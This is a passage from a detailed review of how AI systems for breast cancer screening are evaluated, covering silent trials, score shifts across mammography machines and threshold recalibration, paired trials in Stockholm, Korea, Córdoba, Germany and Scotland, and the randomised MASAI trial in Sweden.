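This affects how to read one of the main results from Kelly and colleagues, a cancer detection rate of 9.33 per 1,000 women for the AI and 7.54 for the first radiologist. In a working programme, that rate counts cancers that doctors have confirmed after a recall. Here, doctors diagnosed about 2.4 of the AI's 9.33 only later, and it is unknown how many of those an earlier recall would have uncovered.

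A live study in Scotland obtained some of the missing outcomes. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a commercial system called Mia at NHS Grampian, which serves the area around Aberdeen. Two people read each mammogram as usual, without seeing the AI's results. If they cleared a woman whom Mia had flagged, the software's marks went to a further human review.

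Of 10,889 women, 1,345 needed this extra review. The reviewers recalled 55 of them, and 11 had cancer. In a study of past records, these 11 flags would have counted as false alarms unless doctors had diagnosed the cancers during follow-up. The reviewers dismissed the other 1,290 flags, most often because the area had not changed since an earlier mammogram. Those women had no further tests, and their three-year follow-up is not yet complete. Even a live study therefore provides the missing outcome only for women whom the reviewers recall.

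Studies that run AI on past screening records also have to make assumptions about how radiologists would have responded to the software. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* assumes that radiologists would accept all of the software's high-confidence classifications, but real radiologists may reject some of them.

Two companion studies from London show how much arbitration matters. When Kelly and colleagues simulated replacing the second reader with AI, the number of cancers flagged by at least one reader rose by 17.7% or more, depending on a service's rules for arbitration. Warren and colleagues then asked 22 readers to arbitrate the cases that needed it at two of the services. The readers overruled many of the AI's correct flags, and the detection rate after arbitration was 7.8 per 1,000 with AI and 7.6 without, which was not a significant difference.

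### Silent running at two London services

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* defines silent evaluation as prospective testing in the intended clinical setting that does not affect patient care. Kelly and colleagues ran their silent phase on 9,266 women between November 2023 and February 2024, at two London services with 12 screening sites. A local computer picked up new mammograms, removed identifying details and sent them to the AI system. Typically, the AI returned a result within 18 minutes of the screening and the first human reading came two days later.

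The researchers had set the threshold using historical data from each service. After about two weeks they checked how many women the AI would have recalled, found the numbers too high and raised the threshold.

| Recall rate | Service 1 | Service 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI, original threshold | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| First reader, same period | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| AI, new threshold | 6.7% | 10.0% |
| First reader, same period | 4.7% | 4.7% |

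The aim was to keep the AI's recall rate within two percentage points of the first reader's. After one adjustment, Service 1 just met this aim, but Service 2 was still more than five points away.

In live use at the original threshold, the software would have flagged about 1,230 of every 10,000 women at Service 2, compared with 530 for the first reader. Radiologists would have had a lot of extra work reviewing the disagreements.

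Yet the AUC was 0.98, the same as on the past records from these services. That figure is less impressive than it looks because it rests on only 73 cancers. Follow-up lasted three months, so the human readers had found all 73. Still, there was no sign that the software had become worse at telling suspicious mammograms from normal ones.

### How the ranking can hold while the threshold fails

AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If every score S rises by the same amount c, a cancer that used to score higher than a normal mammogram still does, so the AUC stays the same. But more scores now exceed a fixed threshold t, and the share of women flagged rises from P(S > t) to P(S > t − c), as if the threshold had been lowered by c.

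An invented example shows how much such a change can affect recall. Suppose the scores of women with and without cancer each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The average is 2.9 for women with cancer and 0 for women without it, which gives an AUC of 0.98. The clinic sets its threshold at 1.58, and then new equipment raises every score by 0.4.

| | Before the change | Scores up by 0.4 | Threshold also up by 0.4 |
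|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer-free women flagged | 5.7% | 11.9% | 5.7% |
| Women with cancer flagged | 90.7% | 95.7% | 90.7% |
| AUC | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

An upward shift in the AI's scores of less than half a standard deviation doubles the false alarms. The AI also catches a few more cancers, so a team that watched only sensitivity and AUC might miss the problem. Raising the threshold by the same amount fully corrects it.

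Distribution shift is a change in patients, equipment or practice that makes live data differ from the data used to tune a system. Kelly and colleagues name several likely sources. The tuning data were eight years older than the live mammograms, and the services had since introduced newer X-ray machines, including the Hologic Selenia Dimensions. The mix of women also differed. Human readers had changed too, particularly at Service 2, where they now raised fewer false alarms. That would not affect the AI's scores, but it widened the gap between the AI's recall rate and theirs.

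The study's data cannot show how much each cause contributed, but the past records had already shown a difference between machines. In the first phase, the AI flagged 10.9% of women examined on the Selenia Dimensions and 6.3% of those examined on its predecessor, the Lorad Selenia. The newer model accounted for only 4,692 examinations, so it had little effect on the overall result, but its recall rate was close to what the two services saw in 2023.

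### The Scottish threshold

The case that Ciurescu and colleagues cite involved the same two machines. In that earlier evaluation, run on NHS Grampian's past records from 2016 to 2019, Mia flagged 48.3% of women for recall at the manufacturer's preset threshold. The manufacturer, Kheiron Medical Technologies, had calibrated Mia on the Lorad Selenia and other machines but had never tested it on the Selenia Dimensions, which the service used. Here too the ranking was good, with an AUC of 0.95 for screen-detected cancers. At the preset threshold, Mia caught 98.3% of these cancers but cleared only 52.1% of the women without one.

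Kheiron used part of the Scottish data to calculate a local threshold. When the researchers applied it month by month, the recall rate jumped at a different date on each of four machines. Each jump coincided with an upgrade to that machine's software. Mia recalled between 8% and 13% of women each month before the upgrade, and between 24% and 39% afterwards. Mia had not changed, and the upgrade made no clear difference to the human readers.

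Setting separate thresholds for the periods before and after the upgrade lowered the software's overall recall rate to 13.0%, compared with 5.4% for the first human reader. Its sensitivity was 91.4%, compared with the reader's 86.1%. Calibration made the software usable as one of several readers, but it still raised far more false alarms than a person.

De Vries and colleagues later used a newer version of Mia live at the same service. Kheiron advised recalibrating it first, but the team lacked the time and approvals to do so and reused thresholds from the earlier work. Mia flagged 14.6% of women. The service also postponed all changes to its X-ray machines until the study was over, which kept the results stable, but a programme cannot do this indefinitely.

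### When a new threshold is not enough

Most programmes use several kinds of machine. If the scores rise on only one kind, a healthy woman examined on it may score higher than a woman with cancer examined on another, and a single threshold then won't suit the women examined on either kind.

When Schurz and colleagues set thresholds on images from GE machines and applied them to images from Philips machines, false positives rose by 63% to 442%, depending on the AI system. The reverse is more dangerous, because thresholds set on Philips images cut the number of cancers detected on GE images by 13% to 33%.

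*AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* describes a Swiss cohort of 22,673 mammograms. With one threshold for all machines, the AI flagged 23.5% of women examined on a Siemens model but only 5.0% of those examined on a Philips model. It did not flag 16 of the 115 screen-detected cancers, 12 of them on Philips images. Separate thresholds reduced the total share flagged from 18.6% to 12.7% and raised sensitivity on the Philips machine from 66% to 77%, still below the 94% that radiologists reached on the same machine.

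Those percentages are based on only 35 cancers, and the researchers chose the thresholds on the same data they used to test them. They suspect that the software was trained on too few Philips images, and suggest that a programme might have to stop using AI on some machines. The Google system may have a similar gap. According to Warren and colleagues, only 0.9% of its training images came from Siemens machines, which make up 16% of the machines in the NHS programme.

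Outside mammography, silent running has revealed a model that could not rank patients at all. *The silent trial* describes a model meant to detect blocked kidneys in infants. Its AUC was 0.90 in development but 0.50, no better than guessing, when it ran silently on new patients. Changing the threshold could not have fixed this, because the model's scores no longer helped distinguish infants with blocked kidneys from those without. The developers traced the problem to differences in the children's ages, which kidney was blocked and the image format. After they corrected these, the AUC recovered to between 0.85 and 0.91.

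### Recalibrating before the outcomes are known

Kelly and colleagues used the recall rate as a substitute because a clinic cannot wait three years to find out whether its threshold is right. The recall rate is available immediately, and large shifts in it appear quickly. At Service 1, the first period covered 1,358 women, enough to measure a recall rate of 11.3% to within about 1.7 percentage points. Only about 11 cancers would be expected among these women, far too few to show whether sensitivity had changed.

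Running AI silently for longer adds cancers to the comparison only slowly. *A Prospective Analysis of Screen Detected Cancers Recalled and Not Recalled* (Smith, Walker-Stabeler and colleagues, 2024) describes a service in South Birmingham that ran Mia silently for eight months. Human readers recalled 416 women in that time, 78 of whom had cancer. Kelly and colleagues estimate that a reliable comparison of sensitivity needs 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers, or 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. Checking particular groups of women, such as ethnic groups, would need that many from each group.

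Software can also do the recalibration. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, propose a method that needs no diagnoses. It compares the spread of scores on a new machine with the spread on a reference machine, and converts each new score to the reference score of the same rank:

adjusted score = F_ref⁻¹(F_new(score))

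F_new gives the share of scores on the new machine that are at or below a given score, and F_ref⁻¹ gives the score on the old (reference) machine with that same share at or below it. If a woman's score is higher than 95% of scores on the new machine, she receives the score that is higher than 95% of scores on the old machine. The clinic can then keep its original threshold.

Roschewitz and colleagues tested this method on mammograms from three makes of machine that were new to their model. On the worst-affected machine, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 rose from 0.30 to 0.65. On the other two, that sum hardly changed, but the method restored the intended balance between sensitivity and specificity. Mammograms from about 250 women screened on the new machine were enough to make the correction. Several of the researchers worked for Kheiron, which had an interest in solving the problem.

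The method works if the women examined on the two machines are similar. If a new clinic sees more cancer, perhaps because many of its women have missed earlier screenings, matching the old spread of scores would push some of those cancers below the threshold. Using human recall rates as a target has a related weakness because it assumes that the readers' current rate is right. Kelly and colleagues also saw large changes from week to week in the women attending, which makes it hard to tell a lasting shift from a temporary one.

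### What a silent run can and cannot measure

Running AI silently in live clinics can reveal practical problems that tests on past records cannot. In the Scottish study, an old coding error logged mammographers out after 30 minutes of inactivity, so the images of 4,992 women, 29% of those eligible, never reached the AI. The software then rejected another 1,260 examinations because they fell outside its intended use. In London, Kelly and colleagues found that the national screening database could not record AI results automatically. Eight of the nine services they interviewed still used paper to tell readers which mammograms to read next.

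Testing the software silently in a live clinic also removes hindsight from the choice of patients. *DEPLOYR*, which describes a system for running such tests at a hospital, warns that researchers sometimes exclude past patients for reasons nobody could have known at the time. The first phase of the London study did this by replacing women who had no later screening. On the day of a mammogram, a clinic cannot know who will come back in three years, so the live software has to score everyone.

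A review led by Adelaide University researchers found a lack of clear guidelines for silent trials and huge variation in how teams run them and measure success (Adelaide University, *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*, 2026). A screening programme that asks a supplier for evidence from a silent trial could therefore receive anything from a check of the data connections to a full comparison with the programme's own readers.

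Even a well-run silent trial still has the missing-outcome problem, because nobody recalls a woman based on a hidden score. It also doesn't show how radiologists would use the software, including whether they would trust it too much or overrule it when it was right. *DEPLOYR* describes the final test of a medical AI system as its causal effect on a clinical or operational outcome, which a live AUC does not measure. Measuring that effect requires a trial in which radiologists see the AI's flags and can recall women based on them.

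## Prospective trials in which each mammogram is read both ways

In a paired trial, researchers apply two reading strategies to every mammogram, and the clinic recalls a woman if either strategy would recall her. Some women have further tests only because the AI flagged their mammograms, and their doctors learn whether the flag was right. Past records and silent runs cannot provide that information.

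### How pairing makes a comparison precise

*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports on ScreenTrustCAD, a paired trial at a Stockholm hospital. Two radiologists and an AI system, Lunit's Insight MMG, each read mammograms from 55,581 women without seeing the others' results. If any of the three flagged a mammogram, two radiologists discussed it, using the AI's score and marks, and decided whether to recall the woman.

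The researchers recorded each reading separately, so they could work out which women each combination of readers would have sent to the discussion and what doctors later found in those women.

| Strategy | Flagged for discussion | Recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist plus AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
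| Two radiologists plus AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

One radiologist plus AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.00 to 1.09. That is a narrow interval for a trial with so few cancers. Pairing makes it possible because most of the cancers were found under both strategies and so add almost no uncertainty to the comparison. The published counts imply that one radiologist plus AI found 19 cancers that the two radiologists missed, and missed 8 that they found. The uncertainty in the ratio depends mainly on those 27:

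standard error of ln(ratio) = √[(b + c) ÷ (n₁ × n₂)]

Here b and c are the numbers of cancers found by only one strategy (19 and 8), and n₁ and n₂ are the totals (261 and 250). The standard error is 0.020, which gives the published interval. If the same totals had come from two separate groups of women, the standard error would be √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂), or 0.088, and the interval would run from 0.88 to 1.24. Each group would need about 19 times as many women, or roughly a million, to match the paired trial's precision.

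The trial mainly aimed to show non-inferiority, with a margin that allowed a 15% relative loss in cancer detection, or about 37 of the 250 cancers. Dembrower and colleagues based this margin on the difference in sensitivity between the most and least sensitive quarters of radiologists. The result was well within the margin. They also concluded that one radiologist plus AI was superior, but the evidence for this is weaker. If the two strategies were equally good, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 19 to 8 about 5% of the time.

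### Discussions and recalls in Stockholm

Replacing a radiologist with AI increased the number of mammograms needing discussion by 21%. (Sossavi and colleagues' review reports this figure as a fall, but the trial's counts show a rise.) Recalls still fell by 4%, because the radiologists in the discussions dismissed most of the AI's flags. For every 100,000 women screened, radiologists would do 100,000 fewer first readings and hold 1,562 more discussions.

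The AI flagged 1,898 women whom both radiologists had cleared. The discussions led to recalls for 87 of them (4.6%), of whom 19 had cancer. Among women whom at least one radiologist had flagged, the recall rate was about 40%. Dembrower and colleagues suspect that knowing two radiologists had seen nothing suspicious made the reviewers more likely to dismiss the AI's flags. They argue that they therefore probably underestimated how many cancers the AI could find.

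The same influence may also have kept recalls low, which matters most for the AI-alone strategy. In the trial's analysis, AI alone found 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04), with 47% fewer recalls. But if a clinic used AI alone for the first reading, reviewers would have no radiologists' opinions to weigh against its flags. They might then recall more women, including some with cancers of the kind that reviewers dismissed in the trial. The 47% figure is therefore a less reliable forecast than the comparison between two radiologists and one radiologist plus AI, which has the same problem to a lesser degree.

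### One radiologist reading twice in Korea

South Korea's screening programme has one radiologist read each mammogram, so Stockholm's results do not apply there directly. In *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer screening in mammography (AI-STREAM)*, Chang, Ryu and colleagues (2025) studied AI as a support for that single radiologist, in 24,543 women at six academic hospitals. The radiologists were breast specialists with more than ten years of experience.

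Each radiologist first read the mammogram without AI and recorded a decision, which the computer locked. The AI's score and marks then appeared, and the same radiologist recorded a second decision. With AI, the radiologists found 140 cancers (5.70 per 1,000 examinations), compared with 123 (5.01 per 1,000) without it. The recall rate hardly changed, at 4.53% with AI and 4.48% without.

Locking the first answer prevented radiologists from revising it after seeing the AI result, but the comparison was still unequal because the second decision benefited from another look at the images as well as from the AI. Watanabe and colleagues' laboratory experiment had the same weakness. The radiologists also knew that AI help was coming, which may have made them less careful in the first reading, or more careful because the computer would record any mistake. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they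 cannot tell which information changed a radiologist's mind.

The study could also undercount any cancers that AI caused radiologists to miss. The final recall decision took both readings into account. If a radiologist suspected cancer at first but dropped the suspicion because of a low AI score, the woman might not have had the tests needed to show that the first decision was right. A diagnosis by another route within the follow-up period could reveal some of these cancers.

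General radiologists, not specialists, interpret most screening mammograms in Korea. Chang and colleagues therefore also had general radiologists read the same images in a simulation that did not affect the women's care. With AI, they found 120 cancers instead of 95, or 26% more, but their recall rate rose from 6.31% to 6.89%. AI alone found 128 cancers and would have recalled 6.25% of the women. AI seems to help less experienced readers more, but this part of the study has the usual limits of a laboratory experiment.

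### Leaving low-risk mammograms unread in Spain

The AITIC trial in Córdoba tested a strategy in which no radiologist reads the mammograms that AI scores lowest. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2026) compares this strategy with ordinary double reading in 31,301 women. The AI strategy cut radiologists' workload by 63.6% and found 15.2% more cancers, but raised recalls by 14.8%.

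According to OncoDaily's summary of the trial, *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, the software was Transpara, which scored each examination from 1 to 10. Under the AI strategy, the 19,917 examinations that scored 1 to 7 counted as normal without a human reading, and two radiologists with AI support read the rest. Every woman also had standard double reading, so no one could miss a diagnosis during the trial because of a low score.

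The AI strategy found 228 cancers and standard reading found 198. The AI strategy found 54 that standard reading missed, and standard reading found 24 that the AI strategy missed. Eleven of those 24 were on mammograms with low scores, which no radiologist would have read under the AI strategy. That is about one missed cancer for every 1,800 unread examinations. The other 13, more than half of the 24, must have been on mammograms that scored 8 or more, so radiologists did read them with AI support but the women were not recalled.

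The recall rate rose from 4.8% to 5.5%. The strategy failed the non-inferiority test, which allowed a relative increase of up to 5%, because the confidence interval for the increase ran from 9.0% to 20.6%. About 220 more recalls led to a net gain of 30 detected cancers. The share of recalled women who had cancer stayed at 13.2%, so the additional recalls were about as likely to find cancer as the usual ones.

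*Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* (Allegretto, 2026) wrongly describes the recall rate as non-inferior. It also reports that the researchers want more study of the legal and safety questions that arise when no radiologist reads a mammogram.

The overall results conceal a large difference between the two kinds of imaging.

| Change with the AI strategy | Ordinary mammography | Tomosynthesis |
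|---|---|---|
| Women | 17,333 | 13,968 |
| Radiologist workload | −62.1% | −65.5% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | +1.6 | Stable |
| Recall rate | +1.3 percentage points | Stable |

A gain of 1.6 per 1,000 among 17,333 women is about 28 cancers, so ordinary mammography accounts for nearly all of the net gain of 30. It also accounts for nearly all the additional recalls. With tomosynthesis, the AI strategy reduced workload but did not find noticeably more cancers.

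A difference between the women is an unlikely explanation, because they were randomly assigned to one type of imaging or the other, according to the trial's registration in Veeva's *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening programs in Cordoba*. Radiologists may already find more cancers with tomosynthesis, which leaves fewer for AI to add. The software may also be weaker on these images, since nine of the 11 cancers with low scores were in tomosynthesis examinations. The researchers chose the trial's size for the two groups combined, so the separate results are less certain. Still, a clinic that uses tomosynthesis should not expect this strategy to find 15% more cancers.

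### AI as an extra reader in Germany and Scotland

AI can also be added as a third reader while keeping both radiologists. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 15,356 women at a German screening unit with six sites. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the result from the AI, Transpara, which sent every examination with the top score of 10 to the consensus meeting. Adding AI raised the number of cancers found from 105 to 115. It also raised the number of consensus cases by 61%, from 1,403 to 2,264, and recalls by 22%, from 689 to 838.

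An extra reader can hardly lower the number of cancers found, because every case that the radiologists flag goes forward as before. The informative results are how many more cancers the extra reader finds and how much work and how many recalls it adds. Lehnen and colleagues reported 100% sensitivity for the three readers together because they counted only cancers that at least one of the three had flagged.

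GEMINI, the Scottish evaluation by de Vries and colleagues, used AI at a later stage, for the extra review described above that follows an all-clear. This review found 11 cancers in addition to the 106 found by routine screening. A third reader had already cleared four of the 11 women at arbitration. The reviews took 30 seconds or less in 63% of cases.

The extra-reader results from Stockholm can be set beside those from Germany and Scotland.

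| | Stockholm | Germany | Scotland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 55,581 | 15,356 | 10,889 |
| Extra reviews because of AI | 1,898 (3.4%) | 861 (5.6%) | 1,345 (12.4%) |
| Recalls from those reviews | 87 | 149 | 55 |
| Cancers found | 19 | 10 | 11 |
| Added cancers per 1,000 women | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

The programmes that reviewed a larger share of women because of AI also found more additional cancers per 1,000. This doesn't prove that the threshold caused the difference, because the three programmes also used different software and screening intervals, but a lower threshold would be expected to have this effect. The results also depended on the reviewers, who recalled 17% of the women they reviewed in Germany and less than 5% in Stockholm and Scotland. Only one in 15 of the women recalled in Germany had cancer, compared with about one in five in the other two programmes.

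The types of cancer found in the German study may be a reason to keep both radiologists. All nine invasive cancers that only the AI found were of a type that tends to grow slowly. The AI missed 13 cancers that radiologists found, four of them triple-negative, an aggressive type. These numbers are too small to establish a pattern, and Lehnen and colleagues present them as descriptive.

### The simulated workflows in GEMINI

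Adding AI as an extra reader does not relieve a shortage of radiologists. In Scotland, live use of this arrangement raised the number of human readings by 6% and recalls by 11.3%. De Vries and colleagues therefore used the recorded readings to simulate ways of reducing the workload, and compared 17 workflows in total.

The main workflow, which the researchers had chosen in advance, combined the live extra review with a simulation in which nobody else read a mammogram if the first radiologist and the AI had both cleared it. It found 10.4% more cancers than routine double reading, with 0.8% fewer recalls and up to 31% fewer human readings. The 31% reduction applies if one person carries out each extra review, but two or three did so in the study. With three, the reduction is 19%.

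Another simulated workflow dropped the extra review and replaced the second reader with the AI whenever the AI agreed with the first reader on whether to recall. It would have cut readings by 44% and recalls by 5.8%, but missed one cancer that routine screening had found. Only the extra review was tested in live screening, so the simulations don't show how the first radiologist would behave knowing that a second person might not look at the images.

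The results also apply only to women whose mammograms the AI read. The IT error left out 29.1% of eligible women and the software excluded 10.4% of the remaining examinations, so the AI read mammograms from only about 63% of eligible women. The 11 additional cancers amount to 1.0 per 1,000 women whose mammograms the AI read, but about 0.6 per 1,000 eligible women. The IT error probably did not bias the comparison, because the affected women had almost the same recall and cancer detection rates as the others. A programme could fix the error, but the exclusions would remain unless the manufacturer extended the software's intended use.

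### Why the detection ratios should not be averaged

The trials gave AI different jobs and set its thresholds in different ways.

| Trial | Role of AI | Threshold | Cancers found | Recalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenTrustCAD | Replaces one of two radiologists | 53.4, set using past local cases | +4% | −4% |
| AI-STREAM | Supports a single radiologist | Marks shown for scores of 10 or more | +14% | +1% |
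| AITIC | Clears low scores, supports two radiologists on the rest | 8 out of 10 | +15% | +15% |
| German study | Third reader | 10 out of 10, not recalibrated | +10% | +22% |
| GEMINI, live part | Extra check after an all-clear | Set using past local cases | +10% | +11% |

The scores are on different scales, so a score of 10 in Korea does not mean the same as a 10 in Germany. AI-STREAM compared AI support with a single radiologist, while the other trials used two. A second radiologist finds some cancers that the first misses, which leaves fewer for AI to find.

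Ciurescu and colleagues pooled three randomised and paired trials, including the randomised MASAI trial, and obtained a detection ratio of 1.13. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.83 to 1.55, so the average is compatible with detecting anywhere from 17% fewer cancers to 55% more. The interval is wide partly because the trials disagree and partly because the method allows for having only three of them, by multiplying the standard error by about 4.3 instead of the usual 1.96. ScreenTrustCAD's own interval, 1.00 to 1.09, is far more useful to a programme that plans to replace one radiologist with AI.

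More trials would narrow the pooled interval, but the average still wouldn't describe any particular way of using the software. In ScreenTrustCAD, the same software at the same threshold, tested in the same women, gave a ratio of 0.98 when it worked alone, 1.04 when it replaced one of two radiologists and 1.08 when it was added to both.

The ratio also depends on the AI threshold that researchers choose before the trial. Dembrower and colleagues chose theirs because, on past cases, one radiologist plus AI found 2% more cancers at that threshold than two radiologists did. A lower threshold would probably have produced a larger gain, with more discussions and perhaps more recalls. A programme should therefore look for a trial that used AI in the role it plans, and consider the detection ratio together with the recalls and workload at that trial's threshold.

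### Why paired trials cannot compare interval cancers

Finding more cancers at screening should reduce the number of interval cancers if the extra cancers would otherwise have caused symptoms before the next appointment. A paired trial cannot test this, because both readings guide every woman's care.

In Stockholm, 19 women had cancers that only the AI had flagged. Ordinary double reading would have missed them. Some of these cancers might have appeared as interval cancers, others at the next screening, and a few perhaps never. Because doctors diagnosed all 19 during the trial, nobody can observe which would have happened. The same uncertainty applies to the eight women whose cancers only the second radiologist had flagged, and whose cancers would have been missed if AI had replaced that radiologist. The combined process missed any interval cancers that do appear in the trial, so they count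 against both strategies.

Longer follow-up still has some value. Dembrower and colleagues plan to look for interval cancers in women who were flagged by a radiologist or the AI but not recalled after discussion, which would show how often the reviewers were wrong to overrule a flag. Chang and colleagues plan to link their data to Korea's national cancer registry, which can show how many cancers appeared after AI-supported screening. But every woman's final result took the AI into account, so there is no group screened without it for comparison. Comparing interval cancers requires two groups of similar women, each screened under only one strategy, which MASAI created by random assignment.

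## The randomised trial of AI-supported reading in Sweden

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned women to have their mammograms read either with AI support or by two radiologists without it. It ran within Sweden's national screening programme from April 2021 to December 2022 and included 105,934 women. When its final results came out in early 2026, it was the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening with reported results, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*.

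### What random assignment adds

Randomisation creates two groups of women who differ only by chance, apart from how radiologists read their mammograms. If doctors find more cancers in one group, the reading strategy is the likely reason. Comparing a programme's results from the year before it adopted AI with those from the year after gives weaker evidence, because the machines, the staff or the women screened may also have changed.

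Unlike a paired trial, a randomised trial lets researchers compare interval cancers between the two groups. Separate groups also make the radiologists' situation more realistic. In MASAI, a radiologist who cleared a low-scoring mammogram was usually the last person to look at it, whereas in the Córdoba trial every woman had standard double reading whatever her AI score.

The drawback is lower precision. MASAI included nearly twice as many women as ScreenTrustCAD, the paired trial in Stockholm, but the 95% confidence interval for its detection ratio (1.09 to 1.51) is more than four times as wide.

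### From the X-ray to the recall decision

Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (2023) that women at four screening sites in southwest Sweden learned about the trial from their invitations and could opt out at the appointment. Only 127 of the first 80,160 women opted out. The trial excluded nobody eligible for screening, so it included women who attend every year because of a family history or an earlier breast cancer.

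Once the radiographer had taken the images, the hospital's image archive assigned the examination to one of the two groups, with equal odds. Neither the woman nor the radiographer knew which, so the assignment could not affect the quality of the images. In the AI group, the process then went as follows:

1. The software, Transpara version 1.7.0, gave the examination a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.
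2. The radiologist could see the score from the start, but read the images first without the software's marks and then with them. Marks were available only for scores of 8 to 10, to limit distraction and false alarms.
3. The worklist flagged roughly the top 1% of examinations, those above 9.8 on the software's continuous scale. Radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false positive.
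4. The radiologist cleared the woman, recalled her or referred the case to a consensus meeting.

In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram and the software analysed none of them. In both groups, the second reader could see the first reader's assessment, as is normal in that region.

The same 16 radiologists read for both groups. Before each session, a radiologist rolled a die to decide which group's mammograms to read.

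The software failed to score 306 of the first 39,996 examinations in the AI group. Two radiologists read these in the usual way, and the researchers still counted the women in the AI group. MASAI's results therefore include the software's failures, unlike the results of GEMINI in Scotland.

### The 2023 safety analysis

Most women in the AI group had one reader instead of two, which might have led to more missed cancers. The researchers therefore planned an early check after about 80,000 women, and could have stopped the trial if AI-supported reading found only 3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with the programme's usual rate of about 5.

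Among 80,033 women, AI-supported reading found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 and standard reading found 5.1. The AI strategy easily exceeded the trial's minimum detection rate, but that limit was lenient. A rate of 3.1 per 1,000, nearly 40% below the rate for standard reading, would also have passed. The difference between the groups fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052). *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, notes that the researchers presented this result as evidence that detection had not declined.

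The safety analysis also shows how the cancers in the AI group were spread across the scores.

| AI score | Readers | Women | Cancers found | Per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 |
| No score | Two | 306 | 0 | 0 |

About 85% of the cancers were in the 7% of women who scored 10. The scale was calibrated to give about 10% of women that score, so even in this trial the scores were somewhat lower than intended.

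The radiologists recalled only 189 of the 490 women in the flagged top group, so they must have often used the exception for obvious false positives. Of the women recalled, 136 had cancer, and they accounted for more than half of the cancers found in the AI group.

Radiologists found only six cancers among the 30,464 women who scored 1 to 7. Leaving these mammograms unread, as the Córdoba strategy does, would have cut the AI group's remaining readings by about two-thirds and missed those six cancers. The table can't show how many cancers the single reader missed in these women. Seeing a low score may have made some radiologists look less closely.

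### Detection, recalls and readings in the full trial

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for all but 19 of the women. The false alarms in the table are the recalls minus the cancers.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading | Ratio of rates (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 | |
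| Cancers found | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) | 1.29 (1.09 to 1.51) |
| Recalls | 1,110 | 1,027 | 1.08 (0.99 to 1.17) |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 | 1.01 (0.91 to 1.11) |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 | 0.56 |

AI-supported reading found one additional cancer for about every 700 women screened. In total, it found 76 more cancers, with 83 more recalls. The share of recalled women who had cancer rose from 25.5% to 30.5%. The trial had far fewer extra recalls per extra cancer found than the German study of AI as a third reader.

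The number of readings fell by 44.2%, from about 2.07 per woman to 1.15, counting those at consensus meetings. Most of this reduction came from the trial's design, which removed the second reading for the roughly 92% of women with scores of 1 to 9. The trial showed that detection did not suffer as a result. Consensus meetings were no more frequent with AI in the safety analysis, though readers working alone might have referred more cases out of anxiety, which would have offset some of the reduction.

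Lång and colleagues estimate that the AI strategy saved one radiologist 4.6 months of work over the first 80,000 women, but nobody measured the time saved. The estimate assumes that radiologists read 50 examinations an hour both with and without AI. The skipped readings were also mostly of low-risk mammograms, which may take less time than average.

### Why the 29% gain does not measure the algorithm

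MASAI compared two complete screening workflows. The AI group had triage, visible scores, marks on suspicious areas, an instruction to recall the highest-scoring women, and a rule that only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone. The control group had none of these, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed.

Some parts of the package probably worked against each other. Lång and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. Removing the second reader for most women may therefore have led to a few missed cancers, but the rest of the package more than made up for them.

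Lång and colleagues also hoped the scores would change how radiologists read, through the prevalence effect that is a nuisance in laboratory studies. A high score would make a radiologist more suspicious and less likely to miss a cancer, while a low score would discourage false alarms. Some of the additional cancers may therefore have been visible to the radiologist without AI, but detected because a high score prompted a recall.

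The algorithm's accuracy still matters, because inaccurate scores would have made the radiologists suspicious of the wrong women. But the results also depend heavily on how a programme uses the scores. The trials in Germany and Córdoba used Transpara in other roles and had a less favourable balance of cancers detected and women recalled, although the women, the radiologists and possibly the software versions also differed.

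A programme that copied MASAI's triage but hid the scores or left out the recall instruction would use a strategy that MASAI did not test.

### One unit, one make of machine and one software version

The radiologists knew which group each mammogram belonged to. They may have read more carefully when reading alone, or less carefully in the control group. Laboratory tests on tissue confirmed the cancers, so enthusiasm for AI couldn't have produced false diagnoses, but it could have influenced who was recalled. Radiologists may also have learned from the software's marks and read the control mammograms better, which would make the measured gain too small.

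Of the 16 radiologists, 14 had more than five years of experience in breast imaging, and 12 read at least 5,000 examinations a year. The confidence interval for the detection ratio, 1.09 to 1.51, is based only on the numbers of women and cancers, so it accounts for chance in how women were assigned to the groups but not in which radiologists took part. Radiologists at another hospital could get a result outside that range.

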